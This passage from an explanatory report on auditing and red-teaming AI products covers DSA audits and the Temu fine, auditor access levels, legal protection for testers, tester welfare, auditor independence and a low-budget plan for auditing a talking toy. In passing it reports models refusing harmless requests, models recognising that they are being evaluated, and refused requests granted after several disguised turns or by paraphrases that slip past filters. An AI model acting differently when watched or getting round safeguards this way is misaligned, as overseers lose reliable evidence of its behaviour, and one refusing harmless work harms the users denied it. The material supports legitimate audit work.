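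There is also some evidence of change. Negative audit opinions on manipulative design, such as menus that steer people towards a choice, fell from about 26% to 5% between the first two rounds. TikTok's withdrawal of its rewards programme from the EU is better evidence, because it removed a feature that paid people to keep watching.

In the fullest case so far, the European Commission fined the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million on 28 May 2026 because its 2024 risk assessment was inadequate. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had written about the risks of online shopping in general instead of using evidence about its own site. The Commission had such evidence, partly from mystery shoppers who bought chargers and other products (Belga News Agency, *EU fines Chinese online retailer Temu €200m over illegal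 product risks*).

Temu's yearly assessment was bad, but it still mattered because it gave the Commission a written claim to compare with what the shoppers found. In New York, the department had no such document from an employer that had decided it was exempt. Temu's case also needed a regulator willing to test the product and able to impose a serious fine. Local Law 144's fines stop at $1,500 per violation, and a large employer might reasonably prefer to pay them rather than pay for an audit.

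On 26 October the Commission accepted Temu's corrective plan. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu will analyse its platform's risks, check whether its recommender spreads illegal goods, and measure whether its safeguards reduce them. It will also examine how sellers use its features to promote such goods. Temu's interim assessment is due within four months, so the first figures on whether illegal goods have become rarer may arrive around the end of February 2027.

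## What limits these reviews in practice

Few reviewers have the powers that the European Commission used against Temu. A consumer group usually has little more access than any other buyer of the product, and an outside researcher relies on an account that the company can close.

### What outputs can't show

Most outside reviewers test a system by entering inputs and reading its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares this black-box access with fuller kinds of access.

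| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own inputs | Fixed test sets and hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by that information |
| White-box | The weights and everything the model computes, with permission to retrain it | Stronger automated attacks, study of the model's inner workings, further training to bring out hidden abilities |
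| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results, details of how people use the system | Tracing a fault to a dataset or a decision |

An auditor with black-box access can prove that a failure exists by causing it, but can rarely rule one out. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They tend to miss unusual failures such as backdoors, which are hidden faults that only a particular input triggers.

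An outsider also can't tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses to discuss knives, the language model may have declined, or a filter may have blocked the word "knife" but would let through "the sharp things in the kitchen".

A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test can change the answers it covers without fixing the cause of the bias. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models often recognise that they may be under evaluation. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

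Companies have argued that outputs are enough. While lobbying the EU in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. For harm audits, outputs are sometimes enough. PIRG's testers needed only the toys to get a list of places to look for knives. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the hospital software by comparing its scores with medical records, and they couldn't have learned who was ill from the weights alone. If a harm auditor can request only one thing, it should often be records of use, though these raise privacy problems that weights mostly don't.

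Companies worry that auditors will leak what they see. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test they like on a model without letting them copy it. Auditors could also work in a secure room, under the kind of legal agreement that other industries already use.

As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading private models had only black-box access and limited documentation. Some regulators can see more. The European Commission, for example, sees a platform's supporting documents when it asks for them. Six American companies have promised auditors, and how much those auditors will see probably depends on their contracts.

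Outsiders gain the most access when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then study the model, but not the filters or product that another company builds around it. Auditors should report what access they had, because readers can't interpret a finding of no problems without knowing what the auditors could examine.

### Terms of service and flaw reports

An outsider who finds a fault may have broken the company's terms of service to find it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies protect good-faith testers from legal action. It also calls for a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for sending each report to every developer it may affect, much like the disclosure centres Majumdar and colleagues propose.

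A company's promise not to sue researchers, usually called a safe harbour, binds only that company. It also needs to cover account suspensions, because an automatic ban meant for people trying to copy the model can end a research project before any lawyer is involved.

Researchers could avoid bans by registering their accounts with the company, but the company would then know which accounts to treat well, and the test would lose the advantage that GAO gets from secrecy. A university could instead hold the list of accounts and identify an account only after the company suspends it, though this would take some trust on both sides.

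### Tests that could be crimes

A company cannot exempt testers from criminal law. A tester could have checked whether Grok would undress people by using a photograph of a consenting adult, but the same test with a photograph of a child might have produced an illegal image, whatever the tester's motive.

The British government accepted that this was a problem in the House of Lords in November 2025, saying that developers and public safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they tested for such material (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The minister Lord Hanson explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that, as a result, developers couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

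The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April and lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The original plan covered only child abuse images. Hanson's amendments added advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers can authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

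The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) protects testers only after ministers have made the regulations and then authorised the testers' organisation, so a team should check that both have happened before it starts. Much of the Act also takes effect only on dates that ministers choose. In late August, its new offence of making, possessing or supplying a child abuse image generator, which carries up to five years in prison, was still not in force.

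That offence has exceptions for Ofcom, the intelligence agencies and people preventing or investigating crime, but the accused has to prove that one applies. A charity therefore has good reason to want permission first. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that ministers will be able to let organisations possess such generators to find out what the generators can do.

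The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that the testing defence permits tests without requiring them, and that some campaigners wanted the law to go further. Another part of the Act, in force since 29 June, may give companies a reason to test. Under it, making or supplying a tool for faking intimate images is an offence, but a maker has a defence if it can prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool on someone without consent. A dated record of tests and repairs would be useful evidence.

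A company without authorisation may still be able to test part of its system. Engineers can disconnect the image generator and check whether the filter stops a written request, so that a failure produces no picture. They should take legal advice first. Outsiders can't run this test because they can't disconnect the generator.

### The strain on testers

Some tests are legal but can still harm the person who runs them. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) write in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that a tester may pretend to be a harasser or a sex trafficker, plan how that person would use the system, and then read the system's answer to judge how harmful it is. Some testers first have to study hate groups to learn how their members behave.

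Social media companies have faced a similar problem. Some of the moderators who remove violent and abusive posts for them have developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and moderators have sued their employers. Most big platforms now offer mental health support and limit how much of the worst material each person sees, though many were slow to start.

Red teamers also have to invent abuse themselves. Gillespie and colleagues warn that this can cause "moral injury", the distress people feel after acting against their own moral code, even for a good reason. They compare it to the loss of self sometimes seen in undercover police officers.

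There is little direct evidence on how common psychological difficulties are among red teamers. Gillespie and colleagues cite one study, in which red teamers, content moderators and data labellers faced similar difficulties. Their own essay is a set of observations by four Microsoft researchers, who say it uses no internal company information.

The usual precautions are warnings, breaks and the right to refuse a topic. But an employee may not feel able to refuse, and a worker with strict targets may not take the break. Even when counselling is available, Gillespie and colleagues point out, people who need help may not ask for it, perhaps because of stigma. Organisers of the DEF CON exercise, however, took it as a sign of safety that nobody used the therapists on call.

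Some think support from other testers may be among the most effective remedies for the strain of this work. It costs little, but non-disclosure agreements have stopped content moderators from talking about their working conditions. A company could write its agreements so that testers can discuss the strain with one another without revealing the flaws they found.

Software can take over some of the unpleasant work by writing the test requests and sorting the system's answers. People still have to read the difficult cases, and a company may spend less on these reviewers' welfare once it has only a few of them.

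### What testers are trained to notice

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of test prompts. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. None had worked on red teaming with an expert from another field, although one said that judging instructions for making poison gas requires a professional.

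Ten of the 22 people reused prompts written by others, and usually adopted the definitions of harm that came with them. Few questioned these definitions, but one removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known collection because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. Another, a researcher working abroad, struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful because the law there differed from the law in his home country.

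Only three of the interviewees came from industry, so company teams may have a better mix of skills. An audit team can make up for much of the skills it lacks by paying a specialist to read the answers, as GAO did when it consulted a bomb squad commander.

### Who pays the auditor

Employees know a system best, but its owner pays their salaries. Feffer and colleagues warn that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, while an outside team that would recommend it often has no power to enforce it. All six exercises they compared found risky or harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model.

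The developers may have been right to go ahead after making repairs, but this is hard to know because they often gave few details. The testers cannot always explain either, since an employee who raises concerns in public may breach a non-disclosure agreement.

Outside auditors have a different problem because they want the company to hire them again. Suppose an auditor charges a company $200,000 a year and would normally keep the contract for five years. If a harsh first report loses the client, it costs the auditor $800,000 in later fees. X replaced FTI after FTI issued negative opinions under the Digital Services Act, and other auditors will have noticed, whether or not the opinions were the reason.

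A single term of perhaps three years, which the company could neither renew nor cut short, would remove most of the pressure on an auditor to please it. The auditor would still need other clients, who might read a critical report and decide to hire someone else. It would be better for a regulator to choose the auditor and the company to pay, but this would require a law and a regulator with enough staff.

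Feffer and colleagues suggest mixing insiders with outsiders, provided that somebody discloses what the team recommended and what the company did about it. A company could start doing this now. Before the audit begins, it should commit to publishing this information, while it doesn't yet know what the team will recommend.

### Is it security theatre?

Feffer and colleagues compared exercises that tested Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude and the various models at DEF CON. All were called red teaming, but they had little else in common. Crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two models were red teamed for six or seven months before release. Some testers with little time kept returning to whichever kind of failure was easiest to cause.

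One developer published all 38,961 of its testers' attacks, but half of the exercises produced no public examples, and nobody reported the full cost. A regulator who knows only that a company has "red-teamed" its model therefore can't tell whether the testing took an afternoon or six months.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that using red teaming to answer every regulatory concern "verges on security theater". They still think the work has some use. In each of the six cases, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

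Their criticism of research priorities is easier to dispute, because a harm audit has to cover harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. Otherwise it could miss an injury to a small group that the majority does not recognise. Of the 104 papers they classified, 69 dealt only with these disputed harms and 19 only with harms that they expect everyone to recognise, such as leaks of private data. They consider this a poor use of effort, partly because it has led to models that refuse harmless requests.

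Since 2024, the EU's AI Act has strengthened the duty to test the most capable models. NIST's ARIA pilot and work by Chouldechova and colleagues on comparing attack success rates have also improved testing methods.

People still disagree about what red teaming is. In the 2026 interviews, 20 of the 22 practitioners treated it as a search for prompts that break a model, and two as a way of detecting bad content. Researchers who see it as a search want to cover as many kinds of prompt as possible, while those who see it as detection measure how well they match existing labels, but a regulator can't tell from either result whether the product is safe enough to sell.

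The best remedy available is the list of questions that Feffer and colleagues wrote for organisers. The questions for before the exercise cover which vulnerability the testers are looking for, why it was chosen over others, and how much risk is acceptable. Those for afterwards include what the exercise cost, who will make the repairs, and how the repairs will be checked. A company can answer every question and still test badly, but critics will be able to identify which answers are inadequate.

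### Harms that don't fit into a session

Of the 22 practitioners, 19 tested models with single requests. One of the other three had found that a model may refuse a blunt request but grant it after several turns that hide the purpose. A team that asked the toys PIRG tested only one question at a time would also have missed how the filters got worse as a conversation went on.

Longer conversations help, but some harms take months to develop. If a child gradually stops playing with friends because a talking toy panda is easier company, no single transcript will contain anything wrong. To detect this, researchers would have to follow families who own the toy for half a year and compare them with families who don't.

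Other harms appear only across a whole society. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is one in ten billion. If they all use the same screening software, and it makes the same mistake every time, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's audit would show the same 10% error rate in both cases, so it would not show that all ten employers were rejecting the same people.

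The software's vendor could find this by comparing decisions across its customers, and so could a regulator with the power to collect those decisions. A single employer can at least ask the vendor how many competing employers use the same model.

### What a small team can do in three days

Three people with no special access can still do a useful review. To audit the panda, they could buy two for $240 and spend most of the first day reading reviews, complaints and news about similar toys to learn what has already gone wrong. The team then picks two or three harms and writes down what will count as a failure, so that nobody changes the standard later. It also records the app version, reads the terms of service and rules out any test that could produce illegal material.

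On the second day, the adults talk to the toy as a child might, using invented names. A few hour-long conversations will probably reveal more than a hundred single questions. If a tester speaks another language that the toy supports, some conversations should be in that language. Anybody can stop or change the subject without giving a reason. When the toy does something harmful, the team starts again and tries the same thing ten times to see whether it was a fluke.

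On the third day, someone other than the tester who held the conversation reads each transcript and marks the failures. It would be worth paying a child development expert for an hour to help with this. The team sends the maker each finding with the exact words that produced it, and sets a date for a reply. If the toy has told a tester where to find knives, parents should hear about it at once. After the toy's next update, the team repeats the conversations that went wrong.

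The team shouldn't call the toy safe if nothing goes wrong, because even 60 conversations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 5%. Feffer and colleagues want testers to list the important risks they knowingly left out. This team's list would have to include what the maker does with children's recordings, because nobody can find that out by talking to the toy.
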